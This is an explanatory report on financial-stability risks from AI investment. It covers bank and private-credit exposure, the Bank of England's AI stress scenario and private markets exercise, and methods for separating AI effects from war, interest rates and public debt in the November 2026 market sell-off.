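Banks can remain exposed to loans they have sold. In the invented deal, suppose the private credit fund bought its $2 billion of junior debt with $1.2 billion from investors and $0.8 billion borrowed from a bank, possibly the one that arranged the original loan. When the data centre sells for $4 billion and the tenant honours its guarantee, the junior debt is worth only about $0.6 billion. If the fund has no other assets, its investors lose everything and the bank loses about $0.2 billion.

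The Financial Stability Board found that banks had extended about $220 billion in credit lines to private credit funds, including undrawn amounts. That is 11–15% of the private credit market, which suggests that banks could absorb quite large losses on private credit. The Fed estimates the largest American banks' AI exposure at nearly $1 trillion, a much bigger figure because it includes loans to big technology companies and utilities. Many of those loans are safe, so the total is a poor guide to the banks' likely losses.

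Undrawn credit lines are a particular concern because developers and funds tend to draw on them when other lenders withdraw. A bank's exposure can then grow as its borrowers become less creditworthy.

### Assessing opacity and filling the data gaps

The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in November. Opacity cannot be measured directly, so assessors have to rely on indirect evidence.

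One method is to compare independent estimates of the same commitments. Cape Fear Advisors counted $1.14 trillion of future leases at seven companies, while the Fed's chart shows about $1 trillion for the same companies at around the same date. A 14% gap in figures that companies disclose suggests a much larger margin of error for private loans.

Analysts can also compare the values that different funds assign to the same loan. Business development companies publish a value for each of their loans every quarter, and several often hold the same one. If one fund values a loan at 95% of the amount owed and another at 80%, at least one has probably misjudged it. A third approach is to look for extra interest on complicated debt. Hyperion's bonds offered this premium at first, but much of it soon disappeared, either because investors understood the deal better or because they stopped demanding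 compensation for its complexity.

When none of these methods works, a committee can calculate an upper limit on losses. The Fed's $3 trillion figure is useful for this, as long as nobody treats it as a central estimate.

Several important figures are still missing:

- the amount and terms of private loans to developers, which the Fed's data on new debt largely leave out;
- the total value of supplier finance and guarantees, which Chicago Booth considers impossible to measure reliably;
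- the commitments of unlisted AI laboratories, on whose rent many data centres depend;
- the final owners of junior debt, especially when a fund has borrowed against it or an insurer has passed its risks to an offshore reinsurer.

These gaps can make a crisis worse. If investors know that someone has lost $5 billion on data centres but can't tell who, they may stop lending to every fund that could be involved. Barr similarly warned that opacity can deepen sell-offs because "it is hard to know where risk resides" (quoted by Lichtenberg).

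Authorities have begun to collect more data. Since the end of 2024, American regulators have required larger banks to divide their loans to non-bank financial companies into five categories, including loans to private equity funds and to business lenders, but no category identifies AI-related loans. The Financial Stability Board set up a task force on non-bank data in 2025. In July 2026, the Bank of England published a framework for monitoring AI's effects on the financial system and plans for better surveillance of market-based finance. Its private markets exercise is examining how stress could spread among funds, companies and banks.

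The most useful addition would be a register of large data-centre loans, listing the tenant, the guarantor and the holders of each layer of debt. Supervisors could then add up all claims from lenders in any country that depend on OpenAI's rent or Nvidia's guarantee. Lenders already have most of this information for their own deals, but no authority can combine it across banks, insurers and private funds worldwide.

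## Running scenarios of a fall in AI valuations

The Fed's $3 trillion figure for commitments is an upper limit on what AI companies might have to pay. Central banks run scenarios to estimate the likely damage from a fall in AI valuations. They assume that share prices fall by a given amount, estimate the effect on the economy, and check whether banks could absorb the losses. These scenarios are not forecasts, and central banks seldom assign them probabilities.

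### From a shock to a bank's capital

Building a scenario takes four steps.

1. **Choose the shock.** The cause of the fall matters as well as its size. If AI proves less useful than investors hoped, growth suffers in every country that was counting on it. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) described another possibility, in which AI raises productivity but competition erodes the profits. AI shares would still fall, but other businesses would benefit from cheap AI.
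2. **Set its path.** A fall of 45% over six quarters averages 9.5% a quarter, which gives investors with debts some time to reduce them. The same fall in six weeks would not.
3. **Pass it through models of the economy.** Poorer households spend less, companies that pay more to borrow invest less, and foreign customers buy fewer exports. Staff estimate these responses from past data.
4. **Calculate the losses.** Staff estimate how many borrowers would default, given the paths of unemployment, property prices and interest rates, and subtract the losses from banks' capital.

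The usual measure for the last step is the common equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio. It divides a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

Suppose a bank has £29 billion of capital and £200 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14.5%. During a recession it earns £6 billion but loses £9 billion on loans and £2 billion on trading, so its capital falls to £24 billion. That alone would lower the ratio to 12%. But the borrowers who are still paying also look riskier, which raises risk-weighted assets to £218 billion and lowers the ratio to 11%.

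### The Bank of England's AI scenario

In the scenario the Bank of England published in July 2026, investors lower their estimates of AI's productivity and profitability, starting in the United States. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, corporate credit spreads widen by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar stays weaker. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points.

| Cause | Share of the effect | Percentage points of UK GDP |
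|---|---|---|
| Wider credit spreads | About 50% | 1.1 |
| Lower share prices | About 36% | 0.8 |
| Everything else, probably including trade | About 14% | 0.3 |

A 45% fall would be severe, but the S&P 500 lost 49% between 2000 and 2002 and 57% between October 2007 and March 2009. Such a fall would take the index from 7,300 to about 4,000, its level in early 2023. That could happen if analysts cut expected earnings by 35% and investors paid 15 times the lower figure, down from 17.7 times expected earnings in early November.

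Wider credit spreads do more damage in Britain than falling share prices because few AI companies list their shares in London, while many British companies borrow in markets that follow American ones. A company that refinances £100 million of debt at a spread 3.5 percentage points wider pays an extra £3.5 million a year in interest, and may cancel an investment as a result.

The result therefore depends heavily on how far trouble in AI shares would spread to ordinary borrowers. If spreads widened by only 100 basis points and the rest of the scenario stayed the same, simple scaling would reduce the fall in GDP from 2.2 points to about 1.4. Spreads have not widened in fixed proportion to past falls in share prices. In 2022 the S&P 500 lost a quarter of its value while spreads on American investment-grade bonds widened by less than one percentage point. In March 2020 shares fell by a third and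 those spreads widened by about three points. AI companies had little debt in either year. Now that they borrow so much, a large fall in their shares would probably affect credit more than the fall of 2022 did.

The weaker dollar makes the scenario worse for British investors. If American shares lose 45% in dollars and the dollar falls by 10% against the pound, a British saver who holds them loses 50.5% in pounds. The dollar has tended to rise in global panics, and if it rose by 10%, the loss would be 39.5%. A weak dollar also makes British exports more expensive for American customers.

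### Estimating the wealth effect

Households that have lost money on shares tend to spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. A rough estimate for the United States needs only a few assumptions:

- households own $50 trillion of shares, directly or through funds and pensions;
- all those shares lose 45% of their value, or $22.5 trillion;
- consumer spending is $22 trillion a year and GDP is $32 trillion.

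The remaining assumption, how much less people spend for each dollar they lose, is the hardest to pin down.

| Cut in annual spending per dollar lost | Total cut | Share of consumer spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $225 billion | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 cents | $675 billion | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 cents | $1,125 billion | 5.1% | 3.5% |

The middle row is close to the best available evidence. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, compares American counties whose residents owned different amounts of stock. When the market rose, jobs and pay in local services grew faster in the counties where residents owned more. The paper estimates that an extra dollar of stock wealth raises annual spending by about 3.2 cents.

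The same method gives a smaller figure for Britain. If households own £1.5 trillion of shares that fall by 40%, and cut spending by 3 pence for each pound lost, they spend £18 billion less, or 0.6% of a GDP of £3 trillion. The Bank's equity effect of 0.8 points is slightly larger, perhaps because it also allows for companies finding it harder to raise money by selling shares.

These estimates overstate the effect on GDP in one respect, since some of the lost spending would have gone on imports. But they leave out further spending cuts by people who lose their jobs and the fall in data centre construction. The effect also takes a year or two to build up, so if shares fall soon after a sharp rise, households may not yet have spent much of the gain and would have less to cut.

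The richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares that households hold. Few of them would miss a mortgage payment if their portfolios halved, so the wealth effect would reach banks mainly through the workers and businesses that depend on wealthy people's spending.

### Why the Bank judged that banks could cope

The Bank of England concluded that its 2024 and 2025 stress tests had already covered a recession at least as bad as the one in the AI scenario. In the 2025 test, British GDP fell by 5%, unemployment reached 8.5%, house prices dropped by 28% and the Bank's interest rate rose to 8%. The combined CET1 ratio of the seven largest lenders fell from 14.5% to a low of 11%, and none had to raise more capital. The 2024 test, a desk exercise calculated by the Bank's own staff, covered two deep recessions, one with high inflation and rising interest rates and the other with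 falling rates.

The gap in severity between the AI scenario and the 2025 bank test is probably wider than the difference between their GDP figures, 2.2% and 5%. Economists usually measure a scenario's effect against a forecast without the shock, while the 5% in the bank test is a fall from the starting level. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 1.8%, a shortfall of 2.2 points would leave GDP only 0.4% below its starting level.

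The comparison is convincing for mortgages, credit cards and ordinary business loans, which make up most of a British bank's lending and whose losses depend on unemployment, house prices and interest rates. It is less convincing for loans to data-centre developers, hedge funds and private credit funds, which could go bad in a mild recession if AI caused it. For the bank in the earlier example, an unexpected loss of £2 billion on such loans would lower the CET1 ratio by about 0.9 points. A bank that starts at 14.5% could absorb that, but several banks might suffer such losses at once and all respond by lending less.

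The 2025 test did cover some of these loans by including a stress on lending to investment funds. The Bank of England discussed lending to private market funds in a separate box in its December 2025 report. In its AI chapter, the Bank also advised lenders to reconsider which of their exposures would lose value together, because a technology company and the utility that supplies it may now be more closely linked than past prices suggest.

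### The assumption that government bond markets keep working

Government debt rose relative to GDP in the AI scenario, but the markets for US Treasuries and gilts continued to function well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences for financial stability could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure. Their continued functioning is the scenario's most important assumption, because government bonds usually reduce the damage from a fall in shares. Investors buy them for safety, which lowers their yields and makes borrowing cheaper for everyone whose interest rate follows those yields.

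Government bonds might not cushion investors' losses after a fall in AI shares. Investors currently expect growth from AI to help governments carry their debts, so disappointment about AI would also hurt the most indebted governments. Hedge funds that lose money on AI shares might also have to sell government bonds.

The next table combines the Bank's shocks of 45% and 350 basis points with three invented paths for government bond yields. It assumes that bond prices move by 8% for each percentage point change in yields.

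| Government bond yields | Rise in the cost of new company debt | Loss on a fund with 60% in shares and 40% in government bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by 1.5 points | 2.0 points | 22% |
| Stay the same | 3.5 points | 27% |
| Rise by 1 point | 4.5 points | 30% |

Companies' borrowing costs rise more than twice as much in the bottom row as in the top one, even though AI shares and credit spreads move identically in both. These results assume that markets stay orderly. If gilts became as hard to sell as they were in September 2022, funds might be unable to raise cash from the assets they had bought for safety.

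A committee should therefore not read the 2.2 points as a worst case. The calculation also considers AI in isolation. *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026), from Britain's Financial News, reports that by November the FPC thought disrupted energy supplies, worries about government debt and swings in expectations for AI earnings had together raised the risk of several vulnerabilities causing losses at once. The 2025 bank test is useful here because it combined a recession with high interest rates, though it didn't model a breakdown in the gilt market either.

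The scenario fixes the fall in share prices at 45%, so that figure already includes any decline from forced selling by leveraged investors. The scenario does not show which of those investors' lenders would lose money as prices fell.

### Scenarios from other institutions

Gita Gopinath, who had recently left her post as the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that American households would lose more than $20 trillion, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion, in an AI correction on the scale of the dot-com crash. She expected the household losses to take 3.5 percentage points off growth in American consumer spending and two points off GDP growth, before counting any fall in investment. Her figures imply a spending cut of roughly 3.5 cents for each dollar lost, close to the middle row of the wealth-effect table.

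The IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) used a much milder shock. It estimated that a moderate correction in AI shares, together with tighter financial conditions, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. The IMF also estimated that global growth could be 0.3 points higher in 2026 if AI delivered its productivity gains, as South Korea's Financial News (2026) reported.

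The ECB focused on how losses would spread. In its November 2026 review, it judged that euro area banks had no material exposure to a correction in AI assets but could still suffer losses through their strong links with non-banks. Broader stress tests suggest that banks start from a sound position. In the 2025 EU-wide test, a scenario in which the EU's GDP fell by 6.3% over three years lowered banks' CET1 ratio by 3.7 percentage points, to about 12%. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 test, large American banks kept a CET1 ratio of 11.6% in a scenario in which share prices halved and unemployment reached 10%.

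| Scenario | Main shocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, AI correction, July 2026 | US shares −45%; credit spreads +3.5 points | UK GDP −2.2 points |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | US shares fall as in the dot-com crash | US GDP growth −2 points, before investment |
| IMF, January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares; tighter finance | World growth −0.4 points |
| Bank of England bank test, 2025 | House prices −28%; interest rate of 8% | UK GDP −5%; CET1 ratio from 14.5% to 11% |
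| Federal Reserve bank test, 2025 | US shares −50%; house prices −33% | CET1 ratio from 13.4% to 11.6% |
| EU-wide bank test, 2025 | Trade and geopolitical conflict | EU GDP −6.3%; CET1 ratio −3.7 points |

The results in the top half of the table differ mainly because the scenarios assume different shocks. The IMF's correction is smaller than the other two, and its result is an average over many countries that own few AI shares. The bank tests, which are not about AI, show that large banks could survive a fall in share prices of the size that worries the committees, provided their losses come from the kinds of loans the tests cover.

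### The private markets exercise

A bank stress test covers only banks, but much of the lending to riskier companies now comes from private funds. Andrew Bailey pointed out in the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* that no economic downturn had yet tested private markets at their current size. The Bank launched an exercise in December 2025 to find out how these markets might behave in a downturn.

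The exercise is the Bank's second system-wide exploratory scenario, a test in which many kinds of firm respond to the same imagined crisis. The 46 participants, all volunteers, include banks, insurers, pension funds, endowments and managers of tradable corporate debt. Seventeen are alternative asset managers, which run private credit funds and private equity funds (funds that buy companies). In recent years they have accounted for about a third of private equity buyouts and half of private credit activity in Britain.

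The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out a five-year crisis and provides around 200 variables. In the first year, conflict disrupts trade and the supply of technology components, and British inflation reaches 7%. A deep global recession follows. British GDP falls by 4%, the Bank's interest rate rises to 7%, British share prices fall by 35%, and spreads on European leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt) widen by 3.9 percentage points. Unemployment later peaks at 7.5%, and the recovery is slow.

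AI valuations also fall and AI development stalls in this scenario, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). But hardware shortages and a wider economic shock cause both, so the results cannot isolate the effect of disappointment about AI.

In Round 1, each firm estimates what the crisis would do to its investments and describes how it would respond. A fund manager might put more money into a struggling company, give it longer to repay, or let it fail. Banks decide whether to renew their loans to funds, and pension funds decide whether to commit new money. The Bank of England then combines the answers to see how much finance would be available to British companies.

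In Round 2, the Bank tells participants how the others behaved as a group, and participants can then change their plans. The Bank can also vary some assumptions to see which ones matter most.

An invented example shows why central banks have to combine the answers. Suppose companies need to refinance £20 billion of debt. Private credit funds plan to lend £8 billion and expect banks and bond investors to supply the rest. Banks plan to lend only £3 billion because they expect the funds to do more, and bond investors plan to lend £2 billion. Each plan is sensible on its own, but together they leave £7 billion of the debt that nobody plans to refinance.

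In Round 2, the funds might respond to news of this gap by extending their existing loans, which would help narrow it. The banks might also respond, by cutting their credit lines before more companies default, which would widen the gap.

The Bank found a mismatch of this kind in its first system-wide exercise, which it launched in June 2023 to examine sudden stress in markets such as gilts. Some non-banks had planned to raise cash by borrowing more against their bonds, but the banks they expected to borrow from did not intend to lend the full amount.

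### Findings so far and the gap around data centres

The Bank published results from the information-gathering stage in July 2026. The 17 managers had invested in or lent to more than 520 British companies with combined revenue of over £230 billion. The median company owed about six times its annual EBITDA. Around 5% of the private credit was due for repayment by the end of 2027, but half by 2030, within the period of the scenario.

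The refinancing dates matter for a company with that much debt. If it has EBITDA of £10 million and owes £60 million at a floating rate of 9%, it pays £5.4 million a year in interest.

| Stage | EBITDA | Interest rate | Interest bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | £10 million | 9% | £5.4 million |
| EBITDA falls by a fifth and base rates rise 3 points | £8 million | 12% | £7.2 million |
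| The company refinances at a spread 3.9 points wider | £8 million | 15.9% | £9.5 million |

The company can pay its interest through the crisis as long as it keeps its old loan. Once it has to refinance, the interest exceeds its EBITDA, and its survival depends on whether the lender agrees to extend the loan.

The funds seem less fragile than the companies. About half had borrowed little or nothing against their investments. Investors cannot withdraw early from the structures that hold 96% of the British private equity investments. In private credit, just under a quarter of investments by value are in funds that allow periodic withdrawals, usually every three months, and those funds can limit the amounts. A sudden run is therefore unlikely to affect most of the market. A gradual decline is more plausible, with funds ceasing to make new loans and companies cutting jobs and investment.

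Claims Journal reported that Round 1 was in its final stages in October. Milliken and Seers (2026) of Reuters reported that the Bank planned to publish the interim findings by the end of 2026, run the second round early in 2027 and publish a final report in the first half of that year.

A bank stress test could not answer the questions in this exercise, however severe its scenario, because it calculates each bank's losses along a fixed path for the economy. If every bank protects itself by cutting credit to private funds, the companies that depend on those funds will fare worse than the test assumed, but the test does not adjust for this. The Federal Reserve partly addressed this problem in 2025, when it tested how the failure of five big hedge funds would affect the largest banks, but it counted the banks' losses and not the effect on companies that lose their lenders. The British exercise,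 in turn, does not test whether any individual firm would stay solvent.

The exercise's scope is a bigger drawback for AI. It covers finance for British companies but leaves out infrastructure, commercial property, venture capital and most lending against assets other than companies. Many data-centre loans fall into the excluded categories. The exercise may show how an insurer or a private credit fund behaves when its investments lose value, which would be useful evidence about the holders of AI debt. It will show little about the recovery value of a half-empty data centre, or about several lenders relying on the same tenant. Claims Journal's sources said in October that officials had discussed AI as a subject for the next system-wide exercise but had not decided.

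## Separating AI effects from war, interest rates and public debt

In its AI scenario, the Bank of England assumes that expectations for AI fall and works out the consequences. In a real sell-off, a committee has to infer the causes from falling prices, and in 2026 the possible causes included war, interest rates and public debt as well as doubts about AI. The cause affects where the committee looks for losses, because higher interest rates hurt every borrower with a lot of debt, while doubts about AI first hurt chipmakers, data-centre developers and their lenders.

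### The overlapping shocks of 2026

War in the Middle East began in late February and closed the Strait of Hormuz. Oil stayed around $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of about $68 over the previous decade, according to the Bank of England's July report. Energy prices fell after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, then rose again after July. By November, government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. Meanwhile, investors repeatedly raised and lowered their expectations of AI companies' earnings.

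Public debt was already rising relative to GDP in many of these countries. Governments had also been selling more short-term bonds, so higher interest rates were raising their debt costs sooner.

In its November report, the Bank of England split the rise in yields between expected central bank rates and the term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond. Expected rates explained most of the rise in Britain, because energy prices were higher and growth had held up. In France, fiscal and political uncertainty contributed more. This split does not isolate the effect of AI, since AI investment is one reason growth held up.

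### AI shares against the rest of the market

The simplest method is to compare the share prices of AI companies with those of all other companies. If AI shares fall by 10% and other shares by 4%, an analyst might attribute 4 percentage points of the fall in AI shares to the economy and the other 6 to AI.

Attributing the larger fall in AI shares to bad news about AI could greatly overstate its effect, because AI shares are unusually sensitive to interest rates. If they react 2.5 times as strongly as other shares, a rise in rates could cause the falls in both groups without any bad news about AI.

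This estimate of AI's effect could also be too low, because the rest of the market includes companies that depend on AI spending. Caterpillar, which sells construction equipment, lost 15% in the week to 20 November, and GE Vernova, which helps to power data centres, lost nearly 13%, according to Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). If bad news about AI also caused the 4% fall in other shares, it accounts for the market's whole fall.

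Comparing AI shares with the rest of the market is most useful when the two move in opposite directions. Choe (2026) reported in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* that on 24 November AI shares dragged the American market down while much of the rest of it rose. War or interest rates are unlikely to explain that difference.

### Event studies

An event study measures how far a price moves in a short window around some news, after subtracting the move expected given how the wider market moved. Many AI events have known dates, including model releases and quarterly results.

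Markets can react days after an event. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but Nvidia's 17% fall came a week later, so a one-day window around the release would have missed it. A longer window catches slow reactions but also more noise. If the daily return on a basket of AI shares has a standard deviation of 2%, chance alone produces a move of more than 4% about one day in 20. Over ten days, the equivalent threshold is about 13% (4% × √10).

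Quarterly results have a known date, but other news can arrive at the same time. Nvidia published strong results on the evening of 19 November 2025. The next morning, the US government released a jobs report delayed by a shutdown. The S&P 500 rose by almost 2% early that day but closed about 1.6% lower. Daily prices cannot show how much of either move came from Nvidia.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi applied the method to American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. This is surprising because investors who expected AI to speed up growth should have demanded higher yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors lowered their growth expectations or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. The releases came before AI companies began to borrow heavily,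 so the bond market might react differently now.

### Factor regressions

A factor regression uses past data to estimate how AI shares normally respond to other prices:

return on AI shares = a + b × return on the S&P 500 + c × change in real yields + d × change in oil price + residual

The analyst then treats the residual, the part of the return that the other terms do not explain, as the effect of AI news.

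Using the S&P 500 in this regression is a problem because AI companies make up about half of the index. Suppose bad news lowers AI shares by 10% and leaves all other shares unchanged, so the index falls by 5%. If b is 1.4, the regression predicts a 7% fall in AI shares and leaves only 3% as the effect of AI. For the other half of the index, with b at 0.6, the same regression predicts a 3% fall. Because those shares did not move, they appear to have gained 3% from good news of their own.

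Replacing the S&P 500 with an index that excludes AI companies fixes the problem in this example, but it fails when bad AI news also hurts companies outside the industry. Controlling for yields can cause a similar error. If AI borrowing pushes up yields and the higher yields lower AI share prices, the regression attributes the loss to interest rates even though it began with AI borrowing. The estimates also rely on years when the largest AI companies paid for most of their investment with their own cash, so the estimates probably understate how much higher rates hurt those companies today.

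### Comparisons across countries

Some stock markets contain many AI companies and others very few. The difference was unusually clear on 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections. The Associated Press reported that day's figures in *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026).

| Many AI companies | Change | Few AI companies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −5.3% | Hong Kong | +3.7% |
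| Taiwan | −3.2% | India | +2.8% |
| Japan | −1.8% | Australia | +2.6% |
| | | Shanghai | +0.1% |
| **Average** | **−3.4%** | **Average** | **+2.3%** |

Investors expected the new Democratic Congress to regulate data centres more tightly, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*. The gap of 5.7 points between the averages probably overstates the effect of this expectation, because the same election also helped Chinese and European shares by raising hopes of lower American tariffs.

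The war makes such comparisons harder, because the Asian economies with the most AI companies also import most of their energy. A committee can partly correct for this by sorting countries by both how many AI companies they have and how much of their energy they import.

| | Net energy importer | Net energy exporter |
|---|---|---|
| **Many AI companies** | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | United States |
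| **Few AI companies** | India, United Kingdom | Canada |

An oil shock should do the most damage to energy importers, in the left-hand column, and bad news about AI should do the most damage to countries with many AI companies, in the top row. India and South Korea both import energy, so India's gain on 5 November counts against oil as the cause of South Korea's loss. However, the United States is the only country in the table with both many AI companies and energy exports, so anything else that affects American shares will distort the result.

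### Models based on the direction of shares and yields

Shares and bond yields move in different combinations depending on the news, and some statistical models use this to identify the cause.

| News | Shares | Bond yields |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger economic growth | Up | Up |
| Tighter monetary policy | Down | Up |
| A rush to safety | Down | Down |

In *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises* (2020), Marek Jarociński and Peter Karadi applied the first two patterns to central bank announcements. When rates and shares rose together, they inferred that the central bank had revealed good news about the economy. When rates rose and shares fell, they inferred that policy was tighter than investors had expected. *Common Shocks in Stocks and Bonds* (2021), by Anna Cieslak and Hao Pang, extends the approach to daily movements in American shares and bonds and also identifies changes in risk premiums.

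The shocks of 2026 are hard to tell apart by comparing moves in share prices and bond yields. Good AI news may raise both, just as good growth news does. A loss of oil supplies lowers share prices and raises yields by adding to inflation. Tighter monetary policy has the same effect on both, and worries about public debt can too.

Bad AI news could push yields in either direction. They could fall because companies would borrow less to build data centres, or rise because investors would doubt that indebted governments could grow out of their debts. An analyst has to assume one direction before running the model, and that assumption largely determines how much of a sell-off the model attributes to AI.

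Adding more prices to these models helps separate the causes. Rising oil prices and falling shares together point to a supply shock, while a large gap between AI shares and other shares points to AI. Even then, the models usually produce a range of answers that all fit the price directions chosen for each shock, so a committee should ask for the range as well as the middle estimate.

### Dividing one fall into earnings, real rates and risk premium

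Another method divides a price fall by channel. Under the Fed's definition of the equity premium, the forward earnings yield equals the real bond yield plus the premium, so

price = expected earnings/(real yield + premium)

The S&P 500 fell 8.6% in a week, from a close of 7,561.67 on 13 November to 6,910.39. The first figure is from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026), and the second is calculated from the weekly changes in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

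The other figures here are invented. Expected earnings are initially $420 per unit of the index, which gives an earnings yield of 5.55%, made up of a real yield of 2.4% and a premium of 3.15%. Lower earnings forecasts explain part of the fall. The rest comes from a higher earnings yield and is divided between the real yield and the premium in proportion to how much each has changed. The calculation uses logarithms so that the contributions add up.

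| | Real yields rise | Real yields fall | Real yields rise, forecasts are out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings after the fall | $412 | $412 | $420 |
| Real yield after the fall | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Contribution of earnings | −1.8 points | −1.8 points | 0 |
| Contribution of real yields | −3.3 points | +3.3 points | −3.3 points |
| Contribution of the premium | −3.5 points | −10.1 points | −5.3 points |
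| **Total** | **−8.6%** | **−8.6%** | **−8.6%** |

The premium is whatever the other two terms leave unexplained. In the last column, analysts have not yet cut their forecasts, so a real fall in expected earnings shows up as a higher premium, as if investors had become more fearful. The same happens if investors start to expect lower AI profits in the 2030s, because the forecasts cover only the next 12 months.

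Different causes can also act through the same channels. War and bad news about AI can each lower earnings, raise real yields and frighten investors. Even after attributing 3.3 points to real yields, the committee has to find out why yields rose.

### How the causes affect one another

Building data centres increases the demand for capital, and if saving does not rise easily to meet it, real interest rates go up. An extra $1 trillion a year of AI investment would be about 0.8% of a world GDP of $120 trillion. Higher rates encourage saving and discourage other investment. If these responses together free up 2% of GDP for each percentage point rise in real rates, rates would have to rise by about 0.4 points to fund the AI investment. If they free up only 1%, the rise would be about 0.8 points. Economists are unsure how large these responses are, so the Bank of England's cautious wording in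 November, that AI investment "may be contributing" to higher real rates, seems about right.

**AI and public debt.** Faster growth makes a given debt smaller relative to GDP, while higher interest rates make the debt grow faster. A government that owes 100% of GDP and runs a deficit of 2% of GDP before interest needs growth about 2 percentage points above its interest rate to keep its debt ratio stable.

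| Interest rate on the debt | Growth in nominal GDP | Debt after ten years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 120 |
| 4% | 4.5% | 115 |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 120 |
| 4.5% | 4% | 125 |

Compared with the first row, AI helps the government in the second row and makes no difference in the third, where higher rates cancel out the extra growth. The last row is the dangerous one, because rates have risen, partly due to borrowing for data centres, but the extra growth doesn't happen. Investors who were counting on that growth might then demand higher yields, even from a country with few AI companies.

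**Energy and data centres.** The hypothetical data centre in the section on off-balance-sheet commitments cost $30 billion with its chips and needed about 770 megawatts, or about 6.7 million megawatt-hours a year if it runs constantly. If electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour, a 50% price rise adds about $170 million to its annual costs. If it has $20 billion of floating-rate debt, a one-point rise in interest rates adds $200 million. A war that raises energy prices can therefore hurt AI companies at least as much by pushing up inflation and interest rates as by raising their electricity bills. A shortage of grid connections would do more harm than either, because a data centre earns nothing without power.

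Because of these links, the shares of a loss attributed to each cause may not add up to 100%. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year and pays 8% interest on $1 billion of debt. If weak demand for AI cuts its earnings to $85 million, it can still pay the $80 million it owes in interest. If its interest rate rises to 9.5% and demand holds up, it can still pay the $95 million. If both happen, it defaults. Removing either one would have prevented the default, so an analyst could correctly attribute the whole loss to AI or to interest rates.

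### The first half of 2026

Share prices fell when the war began but soon recovered. By late June the S&P 500 and Britain's FTSE 100 had both gained around 10% since early December. The two indices probably rose for different reasons, since the FTSE 100 contains few AI companies but includes large oil producers, which benefit from expensive oil. Their similar gains therefore don't show that AI had no effect on US share prices.

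AI companies' share of the S&P 500 is more informative. Suppose it rose from 45% in December, close to the 44% in JP Morgan's basket two months earlier, to 50% in June. The index rose 10% over that period, so if it started at 100, AI companies went from 45 to 55 and the other companies stayed at 55. AI companies would then account for the entire gain. If their starting share were 47% instead, the other companies would have gained about 4%.

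If higher energy costs and interest rates were holding back otherwise healthy companies, shares outside AI would be expected to be flat or weak, and the gain in AI shares would have hidden the damage from the war. A more reassuring explanation is that the United States exports more energy than it imports, and investors gave little weight to the war's effect on American growth. The index alone can't show which explanation is correct.

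The distinction matters because in the first case the market's calm depended on continued good news about AI. Some professionals already treated the risks as connected. The Federal Reserve reported that contacts in the New York Fed's spring survey thought either AI valuations or shortages caused by the war could set off the same fall in risky assets.

### The November 2026 technology sell-off

The November sell-off began with the election and grew much worse after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's board was investigating whether a foreign spy had targeted him.

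The share prices of rival chipmakers are evidence of how the problem spread. They rose in the first days of Nvidia's fall because investors hoped the rivals would win business from it, which is how prices respond to trouble at a single company. By the morning of 16 November, Broadcom was down 5.1% and Advanced Micro Devices 4%, according to the Associated Press's *More drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026). Investors were now worried about the whole industry, which had relied on Nvidia for cash as well as chips.

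| Period | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Dow Jones Industrial Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | −0.9% | −0.4% | +0.1% |
| 16–20 November | −10.0% | −8.6% | −8.0% |
| 23 November | +6.5% | +4.7% | +3.0% |
| 24 November | −1.5% | −0.5% | +0.9% |
| 25 November | −0.6% | −0.3% | +0.3% |

The figures for 16–20 November and 24 November follow from the published closing levels and daily changes.

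On 13 November the fall was mostly confined to technology, and six of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose. In the following week the Dow lost almost as much as the Nasdaq. The part of the Nasdaq's 10% fall that was specific to technology was almost certainly larger than the 2 percentage points implied by using the Dow to represent the rest of the economy, because the Dow also contains Nvidia, Microsoft and Caterpillar. News reports at the time attributed the falls to AI. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), for example, cited worries that the boom might be over.

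The best single test came on 23 November, when Huang returned. Nvidia rose by 31.5% and its customer CoreWeave by 22.3%. No plausible news about oil or interest rates could have caused those gains. If Nvidia made up 5% of the S&P 500 that morning, its rise added about 1.6 percentage points to the index, and other companies added the other 3.1.

But some of the rise would probably have happened without the announcement. Futures prices were already pointing to a recovery beforehand, and Oracle reassured investors the same day that it had secured the funding for a large computing contract.

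Small companies generally rely more than large ones on short-term and floating-rate loans, so high interest rates should hurt them more. By 25 November the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, was up 9% for the year, compared with 1.5% for the Nasdaq. If high rates had been the main reason for the Nasdaq's weakness, the Russell 2000 would probably have done worse.

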